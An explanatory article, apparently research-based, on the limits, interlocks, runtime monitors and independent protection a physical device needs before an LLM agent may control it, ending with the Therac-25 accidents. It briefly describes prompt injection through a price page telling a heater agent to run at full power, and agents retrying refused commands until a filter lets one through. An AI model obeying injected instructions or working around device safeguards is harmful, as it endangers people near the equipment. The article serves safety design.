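# What a physical device must guarantee before an autonomous agent may control it

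## What does it mean for an agent to control a physical device?

An agent is software that chooses and issues its own actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to written requests. Software around the model turns some of those responses into actions. At first, agents acted only on computers, where they searched the web, edited files and wrote code. Laboratories and manufacturers have since connected them to microscopes, robot arms and machines that dispense liquids. An agent controls a physical device when its output can change what the device physically does, for instance by opening a valve or switching on a heater.

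Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from engineers in chemical plants and power stations, who worked out how to run dangerous machinery by computer long before LLMs existed. A household hot-water tank with an electric heater inside is enough to explain the main terms.

### The path of a command

Suppose a householder connects such a tank to an agent and asks for hot water by seven in the morning at the lowest cost. The agent looks up electricity prices, reads the tank's temperature and decides to heat the water to 60°C from four o'clock. An LLM only produces text, so the agent writes a request in a fixed format. Another program recognises the request and passes it to a driver, software that translates a general instruction into the codes a particular device accepts. The driver sends these codes over a network to the controller, the conventional device that runs the heater from moment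 to moment. The controller in a home is a thermostat, while factories often use a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats one program all day.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the controller's work as a loop in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial equipment. A sensor measures the water's temperature and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, the target value, which the agent has just changed to 60°C. If the water is too cold, the controller switches on the heating element. This is the actuator, the part that changes the physical world. As the water warms, the sensor sends a new value and the loop repeats. In industry, each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The agent is not part of this loop. It receives readings through the network and the driver, and may check them only occasionally.

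In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed a general version of this route called the Model Hardware Standard. Its driver gives every device the same basic commands, such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). An agent can reach the driver through typed commands, code or the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. The driver also generates a device description, a file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

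The path in a large plant has more stages. Engineers commonly sort the equipment into levels, with sensors and actuators at the bottom, local controllers above them, then the computers that supervise a production line or a site, and the business network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, places LLMs typically at the top level, where they may work on data exported from the plant. For each level an agent moves down, there is one less layer of conventional equipment that might reject a bad command.

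A bad command can also start outside the model. The driver may confuse Celsius with Fahrenheit, or the network may deliver an old message late. If a loose sensor reports cold water, the agent can reason correctly and still boil the tank. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agents that act outside the chat window, therefore treats the model, the software around it, the environment and the person who delegates the task as four separate parts of one system. The model's performance is evidence about only one of those parts.

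### Four degrees of authority

"Control" covers very different amounts of power, and it helps to separate four.

| What the agent may do | On the water tank | How a mistake reaches the water |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | It reports that the water is at 52°C | Someone relies on a wrong report |
| Advise a person | It recommends 60°C and the householder turns the dial | The householder accepts bad advice |
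| Change a setpoint | It sets the thermostat to 60°C | The thermostat holds a bad target |
| Drive an actuator | It switches the heating element on and off | Directly |

Reading is the mildest of these, but it can still cause harm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in its guidance on control systems that a remote diagnostic connection can divert the control system's processor from time-critical work. It also asks designers to consider whether a fault could let a monitoring-only connection do more than monitor.

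Industrial supervisory computers already send setpoints to the controllers below them, as NIST describes, so an agent that changes setpoints takes over a job that plant designers have always had to think about. Driving the actuator directly is a larger step. If an agent sets the thermostat to 60°C and then crashes, the thermostat keeps holding 60°C, but if the agent is switching the heating element itself and crashes while the element is on, the water keeps getting hotter.

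Permission to change the software does not fit in the table. HSE distinguishes between passive remote access (monitoring), active access (operating the plant) and interactive access (changing the software). An agent that can rewrite the controller's program, or the limits in it, can give itself any other authority it lacks. Many controllers and safety systems have a key switch, and NIST advises staff to leave the key at "Run" except while they are programming.

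### Why control and protection are separate

An immersion heater's thermostat keeps the water at a useful temperature, but it is a mechanical part that wears out. Until the product standard changed, it was the only protection against overheating that many British immersion heaters had. According to the trade magazine Building, the plumbing was the back-up, because if the thermostat stuck, overheated water would eventually warm the cold-water cistern and the occupants would notice.

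People do not always notice a failed thermostat in time. The Chester Chronicle reported the inquest into the death of Rhianna Hardie, a ten-month-old in Taunton. An ageing thermostat had let hot water flood the cold-water tank, which overheated and released its contents over her cot. *Scalding risks*, from the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, records two similar fatal incidents within four years. The thermostat was only part of the cause. HSE's *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems* attributes the incidents behind its alert mainly to plastic cisterns whose bases were not fully supported. But the Electrical Safety Council (2008) pointed out that a simple upgrade to the heater would have prevented the fault, because modern heaters have a cut-out that stops the heating when the thermostat fails, before the water gets hot enough to weaken the cistern.

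A hazard is a possible source of harm, in this case a large volume of near-boiling water. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A safe state is the condition a device must reach or keep when a fault occurs. For the tank, that means the heater is off, but some equipment is dangerous when it stops. HSE gives the example of a process that needs emergency cooling. A safety function is the complete protective action, from the sensor to the actuator, that brings about the safe state. A demand is any event that requires the safety function to act.

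An interlock is a mechanism that prevents or stops an action unless stated physical conditions hold. The tank's cut-out is one because it allows heating only while the water is below a fixed temperature. HSE uses the word more narrowly, for mechanisms that block a hazardous command from an operator or a control system before it takes effect. It uses "trip" for a mechanism that acts after a limit has been crossed.

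*Building* explains that the European product standard requires the cut-out's sensor and contacts to work independently of the thermostat, and requires a person to reset the cut-out by hand. If the two devices shared a sensor, its failure would disable both. If the cut-out reset itself, a tank with a broken thermostat could go on cycling near boiling point for months, with only the cut-out limiting its temperature. The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* goes further for sealed tanks, calling for a thermostat holding about 60°C and at least two independent safety devices. One acceptable arrangement is a cut-out and a relief valve, with the cut-out acting first.

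Industrial plants also distinguish control from protection. Ordinary control keeps the process within its normal operating limits, and protection acts at the wider limits of safe operation. NIST notes that plants traditionally kept their safety systems unconnected to the control system, so that a control failure could not disable the protection. Some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one product. This is convenient, but once an agent has access to the control side, any such link needs close examination as a possible route to the protection.

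HSE's rule for risk assessments makes the division between control and safety stricter. Assessors must treat the control system as a possible cause of accidents and may not credit it with reducing risk. No one may claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years of continuous running. An agent that sends setpoints clearly belongs with the control system, and months of reliable operation would not change that. CISA's guidance states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

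### The central question

Which properties must the device have so that a wrong command, from any source, cannot cause serious harm?

The tank's cut-out is a small example of the kind of guarantee a device must provide. It responds to the water's temperature, so it opens at the same point whether the command came from a worn thermostat, a householder who typed 600 for 60, an agent that misread a price list or an intruder on the network. An engineer can test it directly by bypassing the thermostat, heating the tank and seeing whether the power goes off, but there is no comparably simple test for whether an agent will always mean well.

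For this reason, the question is separate from whether the agent is competent or well intentioned. Zhu and Cai similarly distinguish three improvements that people often group together as "autonomy": choosing better actions, having more actions available, and having better authorisation, containment and recovery. They find the first two better documented than the third. They also suggest that a laboratory agent restricted to approved procedures behind interlocks may be more trustworthy than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted network access and credentials.

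Competence still matters, because a poor agent can ruin a batch of product without leaving the safe limits. It can also weaken the case for relying on the protective system by triggering it too often. HSE requires that control failures not place demands on the protective system more often than its designers anticipated, and it treats a safety function as "low demand" only if it has to act no more than once a year. An agent that triggers the cut-out every week changes the conditions under which engineers judged the cut-out adequate.

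A device can also easily seem protected when it is not. The tank's cut-out acts at 98°C to protect against runaway heating, but it doesn't stop an agent from setting the thermostat to 80°C, and water at that temperature will badly scald anyone who puts a hand under the tap. A designer has to identify the other hazards and deal with each. Such design cannot prevent some harms, because a laboratory machine can mix a poison while working exactly as its maker intended.

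### What changes when the commands come from an agent

Safety engineers have always allowed for errors in the source of commands. HSE usually assumes that a trained operator in a well-designed system has a one-in-ten chance of failing to respond correctly to an alarm, or one in a hundred at best. Fixed programs also fail, but designers have decades of experience with how both operators and fixed programs fail. By contrast, HSE's guidance, which predates LLMs, already classed direct process control by a learning system as "novel" and in need of its own risk assessment.

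An agent differs most obviously from a fixed program or an operator in the range of commands it may issue. A fixed program can issue only the commands its code allows, and engineers can test it at length before it runs. An operator improvises, but within training and habit. An agent can combine any of the commands open to it, in an order nobody has tried. It may also respond differently to the same prompt. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, said that the same prompt often does not give him exactly the same output. CISA's guidance notes that developers usually build randomness into an LLM's responses, which is a simpler explanation than Velegalati's, that the AI is learning.

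Agents also experiment to learn how a device behaves. Anthropic describes Claude adjusting a laser, checking through a camera how the beam had moved, and trying again until it understood the setup. Trial and error is a sensible way to align a laser at low power, but a much worse way to find out how hot a tank can get, because, as Zhu and Cai observe, the physical world has no general equivalent of restoring an earlier version of the software.

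An LLM takes time to produce each response, and CISA warns that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some industrial processes. Yet an agent can also act faster than the people watching it, and problems can escalate before operators notice them. An agent can avoid the delay of reasoning at each step by writing a script, as Claude did once it had learned to align the laser. Its script did the whole job as a single command. Such a script is as repeatable as any fixed program, but it may have been written only minutes earlier, and an engineer may not have read it.

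An agent can also be manipulated through its inputs. A conventional program that fetches electricity prices extracts a number and ignores the rest of the page. An agent reads the text, which may include an instruction to run the heater at full power. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Zhu and Cai stress that it becomes a matter of action security once the model can operate something, and that the hostile text can arrive in a web page, a document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. People fall for false instructions too, but most would question a heater instruction that appeared in a price list. In principle, even the device description could contain hostile text, since part of it may be ordinary prose that the agent reads and relies on.

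Finally, an agent's behaviour can change when its developer updates the model. NIST expects both the vendor and the user to test a software change thoroughly before it goes into industrial equipment, and the plant may have to schedule the shutdown weeks ahead. A model that runs on its developer's own servers can change without any testing or scheduled shutdown at the plant. CISA also describes a slower problem called drift, where the model stays the same but conditions at the plant move away from those in its training data. In both cases, the tests that engineers ran when they first connected the agent may no longer cover the commands the device receives, so the device's protection has to hold for commands that never appeared in those tests.

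## Which limits must the device declare and enforce?

Nobody can list in advance every bad command an agent might send, so engineers define the conditions the device has to stay within. The safe envelope is the set of physical states, and of commands in each state, from which the device can still prevent harm. The device has to enforce this envelope and should also declare it, usually in the device description, so that an agent can plan within the limits instead of discovering them when its commands are refused.

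### Why a permitted range is not enough

The simplest limit is a range of accepted values. A thermostat that accepts only 40 to 65°C will reject 600 from a householder and 140 from an agent using Fahrenheit. Every device should have such ranges, but a command within them can still cause harm if it changes something too fast, runs too long or arrives at the wrong time.

The safety filter in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) limits how quickly motor torque may change, because an abrupt change can damage the actuators even if the torque itself is acceptable. Limits on duration are easy to leave out. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a sputtering system, a machine that builds up very thin coatings. The machine's safety layer contains no model of the coating process, and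 the bounds on coating thickness, run duration and how fast the power may ramp up are project policy that no interlock enforces.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, applied several of these further limits to a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Their LLM agents could change one setpoint per run. A separate program checked whether that setpoint was allowed in that run, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then checked the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the previous change. Over 14 runs it refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the temperature or dew point into its target band in 12 runs.

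The nine cumulative refusals matter most here because an agent can move a setpoint far from its starting value through small steps. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not the limits, so many of the refusals may reflect missing information more than poor judgement. This is a good reason for a device to declare its limits as well as enforce them.

Other hazards come from combinations of conditions or from the order of actions. *SafeMind* (2025) gives the example of opening a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure, two actions that are harmless in the reverse order. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses rules against such hazards in formal logic for household robots. Some rules set a condition that must always hold, such as keeping kitchen paper away from the oven while it is on. Others require one event to follow another, perhaps by a deadline, as when a robot must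 turn the stove off within ten minutes of lighting it. A program can confirm that the robot's plan includes turning off the oven, but it can't tell from the plan whether the paper is far enough away. A device can therefore enforce a ban on a combination only if it can sense every condition involved.

### A tank that must not overflow

A storage tank shows how to derive a limit from the physics. Suppose an agent fills the tank through a motorised valve and nothing drains out. The level must stay below 4.0 m. It can rise at up to 0.02 m/s, and the inflow takes 20 seconds to stop after the command to close the valve.

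Limiting the valve to between 0% and 100% open gives no protection, because the valve cannot move outside that range. A narrower range only delays the overflow. If the flow is proportional to the opening, a valve held at 10% raises the level at 0.002 m/s, and the water rises from 3.0 m to 4.0 m in a little over eight minutes.

A limit on the level itself is more useful, but the device must act before the water reaches 4.0 m. If the inflow stayed at its full rate for the whole 20 seconds after the command to close, the level would rise another 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 m, so the device must command the valve to close at 3.6 m. In practice the flow decreases as the valve closes, so the water should stop a little below 4.0 m.

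A slower fill needs less room to stop. In general, the permitted rate of rise is the remaining margin divided by 20 seconds:

permitted rate = (4.0 − level) / 20

| Level | Highest permitted rate of rise | Widest permitted valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 m or lower | 0.02 m/s | 100% |
| 3.8 m | 0.01 m/s | 50% |
| 3.9 m | 0.005 m/s | 25% |
| 4.0 m | 0 | Closed |

The permitted range for the valve depends on the state of the tank. Suppose the water level is rising at 0.01 m/s and has reached 3.7 m when the agent asks to open the valve fully. The device must refuse, because the level could rise another 0.4 m, to 4.1 m, before the inflow stopped. It could have accepted the same request a minute earlier, when the level was 3.1 m.

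When the actual rate reaches the permitted rate, the device has to close the valve completely. Gradual throttling would not be safe with this valve, because each reduction could also need 20 seconds to take effect while the water kept rising.

Robots that work near people need the same kind of rule, but for distance instead of level. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the distance between robot and person to be at least the maximum closing speed multiplied by the delay in sensing and deciding, plus a fixed braking allowance. For that allowance, it suggests 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance.

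### Safe sets, invariant sets and barriers

The tank's safe set contains every state in which the level is below 4.0 m. A tank at 3.9 m with its valve fully open is in this set, but on the designer's worst-case figures, no available command can stop it from overflowing. The device should therefore enforce an invariant set within the safe set, meaning one that some available control can always keep the system inside. For the tank, the invariant set contains the combinations of level and inflow rate that satisfy the rule above.

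Control theorists call this property controlled invariance. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes it from forward invariance, which means that the controller in use keeps the system inside the set. Controlled invariance depends on properties of the equipment, such as how fast the valve closes, so a manufacturer can establish it before anyone connects an agent. To achieve forward invariance, the manufacturer must also supply a controller or a filter that uses the equipment correctly.

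A barrier function turns the invariant set into a test for each command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank, h is the remaining margin, 4.0 − level. The barrier condition is that, in every state, some available control satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

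Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the water rises, so choosing α(h) = h/20 gives the tank's rule.

An older theorem, published by Nagumo in the 1940s, requires only that the margin not shrink at the boundary. It would allow full flow at 3.99 m, which is acceptable only if the valve closes instantly. The barrier condition applies throughout the set, so a filter can reduce the flow earlier and more gradually. Of the controls that meet the condition, the filter of Ames and colleagues selects the one closest to the original request. With a fast valve, an agent that asked for 100% at 3.8 m would get 50%, and the level would approach 4.0 m without reaching it. The basic theorem assumes that controls take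 effect at once, so the tank with the slow valve needs the complete cut-off.

The condition also covers a system that noise or a modelling error has pushed outside its set. At 4.1 m, the tank's rule gives a permitted rate of −0.005 m/s, so the level has to fall, which is impossible without a drain. By working through the condition this way, a designer can find out that the device lacks an actuator it needs.

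### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance means supervising a controller while it operates, usually because nobody could prove beforehand that it was safe. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since carried the idea into flight control and spacecraft. On the tank, it would work like this:

1. The untrusted controller, here the agent, requests a valve position.
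2. The monitor reads the level and calculates whether the fallback could still keep it below 4.0 m if the valve followed the request until the next check.
3. The switching rule passes the request on if the answer is yes. Otherwise it transfers control to the fallback.
4. The trusted fallback, a controller simple enough for engineers to verify, closes the valve. It keeps control until someone has drawn the level down to, say, 3.4 m, so that control does not flip back and forth.

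The interval between checks reduces the margin. If the monitor runs once a second, the level can rise by 0.02 m before the next check, so the full-flow cut-off has to move down from 3.6 m to 3.58 m. The monitor has to run independently of the agent's commands, because the agent may think for a minute between them.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), these measures are meant to limit the learned controller's authority, so that it operates only while the conditions for safety hold. They do not verify the agent. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, as they are to anyone who pays a developer for access to its LLM.

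Device-enforced limits appeal to device makers because the safety argument should still hold when the agent changes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that it can, but they also show that a common design fails. Many filters test each proposed action separately, with a small chance of passing a bad one. An agent that receives a refusal will often try something else, even if it is not hostile. If the filter has a 5% chance of passing a bad action, every proposal is bad, and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty.

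Wan and colleagues' remedy is to compute the full set of permitted commands from the device's state, using nothing the agent supplies, and to bound the chance that the set contains any bad command. This bound holds for any agent, including one that replaces another halfway through a job, provided that the agent has no other route to the actuator and engineers have verified the fallback. The tank's table is such a set. At 3.8 m it permits openings up to 50%, however many times the agent asks for more.

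### Filters around language-model agents

Researchers have recently tried such filters on LLM agents, mostly in simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz (*OperAItor*, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 11 independent safety functions that the agent could not bypass. They introduced faults, such as failed pumps and lost cooling, in 20 scenarios and compared five ways of checking the agent's commands. All five rejected setpoints outside their allowed ranges. The results support the researchers' point that a command which passes this check can still hasten a shutdown.

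| Set-up | Scenarios in which the plant stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| Agent, with only the basic check | 9 |
| A second call to the same LLM judges each command | 11 |
| A simulation runs each command 30 minutes ahead | 5 |
| Fixed rules check evidence, authority and procedure | 5 |
| Fixed rules and a simulation | 6 |

These figures are for one small model, GPT-5 nano, which could make a new decision every five minutes. With a weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, fixed rules cut the stops from 13 to 7, while the LLM judge raised them to 15. A judge built on the same model may share the agent's mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so the difference between 5 and 6 means little, and they paused the simulated plant while the agent computed each decision. A plant stop can be a safety function working as intended, so the better filters reduced how often that protection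 had to act but did not replace it. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, the plant was already beyond recovery by any single command they evaluated.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small language model on the eventual outcomes of actions, so that it could act as both monitor and fallback for agents steering a simulated car around obstacles. When the model drove the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, against 39.5% for GPT-5 prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning. A monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash gave its warnings too late for any steering to help. It checked whether the car would stay in the safe set (states where it has not crashed), when it should have checked the invariant set (states from which it can still avoid crashing). Refusing the agent's command did not help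 either, because the car keeps moving without steering commands. The trained filter still failed in 18.8% of runs, so although a learned filter can make an agent much better, it falls far short of what a device needs to guarantee.

Simulating each change before applying it does not catch every dangerous sequence of changes. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), an LLM set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. In some runs, the agent began to adopt the column's drifting output as its new target. The early proposals passed all nine checks comfortably because the danger came from the proposals that would follow.

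The gate intervened once the drift approached a limit, and at the worst-affected operating point it cut the largest accumulated purity error from 11.46 to 0.77. But it could not return the column to its specification, because its safe action restored the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. It also rejected the agent's own late attempt to return to the specification. A one-line change to the prompt prevented the drift, which had occurred in six runs in ten, from occurring in any. For a device maker, the more useful conclusion is that a fallback should always lead to a state that engineers chose in advance, never to the last target the gate accepted from the agent.

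### Objections to relying on an envelope

A calculated limit is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. If wear lengthens the valve's closing time from 20 to 30 seconds, cutting full flow at 3.6 m lets the level reach 4.2 m. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that barrier guarantees degrade when assumptions about the environment fail. The best response is to rely on as few assumptions as possible. The tank's rule needs only a maximum rate of rise and a maximum stopping time. Engineers can measure both, add an allowance and repeat the test every year. A filter that simulates the plant depends on the whole model. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their filter an exact model of the plant, so their results don't show how it would perform with an inaccurate one.

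Faulty sensors are harder to deal with. The device can allow for an error of known size. If the gauge may read up to 0.1 m low, for example, the device should cut full flow at an indicated 3.5 m. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error, among the things a safety filter needs. A margin does not help if the gauge is stuck at 3.0 m, because a half-empty tank and a nearly full one then give the same reading. Wan and colleagues prove that if two states produce identical readings, but a command is harmful in one and useful in the other, a filter that allows the harmful command at most 1% of the time must also block the useful one at least 99% of the time. Better software cannot remove this limit, but a second sensor that works on a different principle can make the two states distinguishable.

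An envelope also cannot cover a hazard that nobody listed. Permitting only named actions, as Joo and Kim did with one setpoint per run, blocks every action the designers did not consider, but it does not help when a permitted action is hazardous, for example if the agent fills the tank with a liquid that reacts with what is already there. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can cover everything, because the relevant information becomes available at different stages. A check on the request can establish whether the person may order the work, sensors can then show whether the surroundings are suitable, and only monitoring during the action can show whether the motion stays safe. I find no complete answer to the objection in this work, so the hazard study behind the envelope matters at least as much as the mathematics.

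Finally, an envelope can be so tight that the device is useless. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a sufficiently cautious layer could block every action and still count as safe. Rosenthal's gate came close to blocking everything. Of its 590 interventions, 534 arose because the column's normal purity target was exactly at a safety limit, so tiny fluctuations counted as violations. At one otherwise well-behaved operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first decision. Process designers therefore have to set targets and limits together, with room between them.

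Engineers can also widen an envelope without weakening it. Limits calculated in advance need little computing power but must assume the worst case, while limits that the device recalculates from current conditions allow more but require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two by doing the heavy analysis beforehand and adjusting the result during operation. It also provides several fallback controllers, since one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. Better hardware can widen the envelope too. If the tank's valve closed in 5 seconds instead of 20, the device could allow full flow up to 3.9 m.

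## What must stop a command that breaks the limits?

A limit only protects people if some mechanism refuses or stops commands that break it. That mechanism can be anywhere between the model and the moving part. For example, the storage tank's main rule is that a valve filling at full flow must start to close at 3.6 m. This rule could be a sentence in the agent's prompt or a float switch wired to the valve. A confused agent could ignore its prompt, but the switch would close the valve whatever the agent commanded.

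### Six places to enforce a limit

The table runs from the weakest place to the strongest.

| Place | Who or what can change the limit | What the limit survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Whoever writes the prompt and, in effect, any text the agent reads | Very little | A model that misreads or disregards them |
| Tool code, which turns requests into commands | Its developer, or an agent that can edit files on the same computer | Bad values from the model | A bug, or another route to the device |
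| Gateway on the network | Network administrators | A faulty or hijacked agent computer | A command from inside the plant's network |
| Controller firmware | The manufacturer and anyone able to install an update | Bad commands from any sender | A fault in the controller or its sensor |
| Separate safety controller | Engineers with access to its programming tools | Failure of the ordinary controller | An error in its own program, or a part it shares with the controller |
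| Hard-wired or mechanical device | Someone with tools at the equipment | Any software failure | Wear, a wrong setting or a physical bypass |

It is worth including the limits in the agent's instructions, because an agent that knows them will send fewer commands that break them. But CISA lists prompt injection as one way an attacker can get past an AI system's guardrails.

Many agent developers put their checks in tool code. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether a task suits a robot before the task starts, then monitors the robot during the task. The design also keeps some constraints on the robot itself, where they still apply if another program contacts the robot directly.

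CISA prefers gateway designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no permanent way in. This works for an agent that only reads data or gives advice. An agent that changes setpoints needs some inbound path, so the gateway must allow a short list of commands and block everything else. The gateway also needs the current water level to apply the tank's rule.

Firmware is the first place where a check applies to commands from every sender. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes a fixed layer of non-AI logic that validates each action before the device executes it, for instance to stop an agent from overheating a boiler. The design also allows firmware updates over the network, so anyone who gained control of the updates could remove the check.

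A device that an agent controls must at least enforce its limits in firmware. Where a wrong command could seriously injure someone, firmware alone is not enough, because the controller that runs it may fail.

### Permissives and trips

A permissive is a condition that must hold before an action can start. A trip forces the action to stop when a condition fails. Inst Tools, a website for instrument engineers, illustrates both with a pump. The pump cannot start until its suction valve is open, and if the valve closes while the pump is running, the pump stops. Reopening the valve does not restart the pump, because an operator must first reset the trip.

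The permissive alone would not protect this pump. A permissive usually stops acting once the action has begun, according to the engineering site Automation Forum. An agent could open the valve, start the pump and then close the valve for another task, and each command would have been acceptable when it arrived. Any hazard that can develop during an action therefore needs a trip.

Permissives have an advantage when the dangerous action has not yet begun. The safety consultancy Kenexis gives the example of a reactor that must reach a safe temperature before oxygen enters. The oxygen valve is already closed, so the protection depends only on the temperature sensor and the logic, not on the valve moving. Kenexis says engineers must still treat such a permissive as a safety function if its purpose is to prevent harm.

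Control over the reset matters as much as the stop itself. Inst Tools says that only a logged-in operator with the right permissions should be able to reset a trip, and only once the condition has cleared. An agent should not have that permission, because software often retries after an error. Retrying is reasonable when a web page fails to load, but not when a pump has stopped to prevent damage.

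Device makers also use these words inconsistently. Inst Tools calls a trip that resets itself an "interlock". The OPC Foundation's *5.3.4 Interlocks*, part of a specification for subsea equipment, uses the word for a permissive that some operators may override. A device description should therefore state what each limit does, who can reset it and whether anyone can override it.

### Independence and common-cause failure

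Protection is independent of control if no single failure can defeat both. The two must not share a sensor, processor, power supply or network whose failure would defeat both. Write access must also be separate, because an agent or intruder who can change both programs can disable both, even if the programs run on separate computers.

The storage tank's controller and its protection need separate sensors, as the hot-water tank's thermostat and cut-out do. A shared valve is easier to overlook than a shared sensor. If the protection closes the same valve that the agent controls, it cannot stop the water when that valve jams open, however many sensors detect the rising level. The tank therefore needs a second way to stop the inflow, such as another valve or a switch that cuts power to the supply pump. A shared power supply may be acceptable if losing power stops the inflow.

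In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose each of two float switches fails to respond one time in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each switch's failures come from sludge that jams both, they fail together slightly more than one time in 1,000. Adding a third identical switch would barely help. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank might help more, since what jams a float may not affect it.

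Software makes this problem worse, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Two controllers running the same code protect against a burnt-out chip but not against an error in the code.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the standard example of software replacing independent protection. Leveson and Turner reconstructed its history from lawsuits and regulators' records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

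The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable moved either magnets to spread the electrons or the target and a filter for X-rays into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror helped staff aim the machine, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

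On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. The computer only made the machine more convenient to use. AECL chose to omit some of this protective hardware from the Therac-25, where a single computer positioned the turntable, checked its position and switched on the beam. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode as 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

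AECL installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
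| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The program needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and one part of it had already finished reading the prescription. Leveson and Turner explain that the turntable could then follow the correction while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software appears not to have checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

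The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and understated the dose because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. In March, the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam struck the patient a second time. Such pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Operators could clear a pause with one keystroke up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

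The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program skipped its permissive, the check of the turntable, whenever a certain counter was at zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through the set-up routine, but it could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with only the mirror in its path.

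AECL had missed an earlier chance to restore independent protection. After the Hamilton accident, it suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position, though it could not reproduce the fault. It rearranged the signals so that one faulty switch could not give the computer a wrong position, and told hospitals that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. But the same computer still read all the switches, so a software error could defeat them all. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate position sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one then, and four more accidents followed.

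The Therac-20 provides the best evidence of how much the missing hardware mattered. It contained the same error that killed two patients in Tyler, Texas, but its independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers. This happened whenever a new class of students began using the machine, and the physicist Frank Borger traced it to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions.

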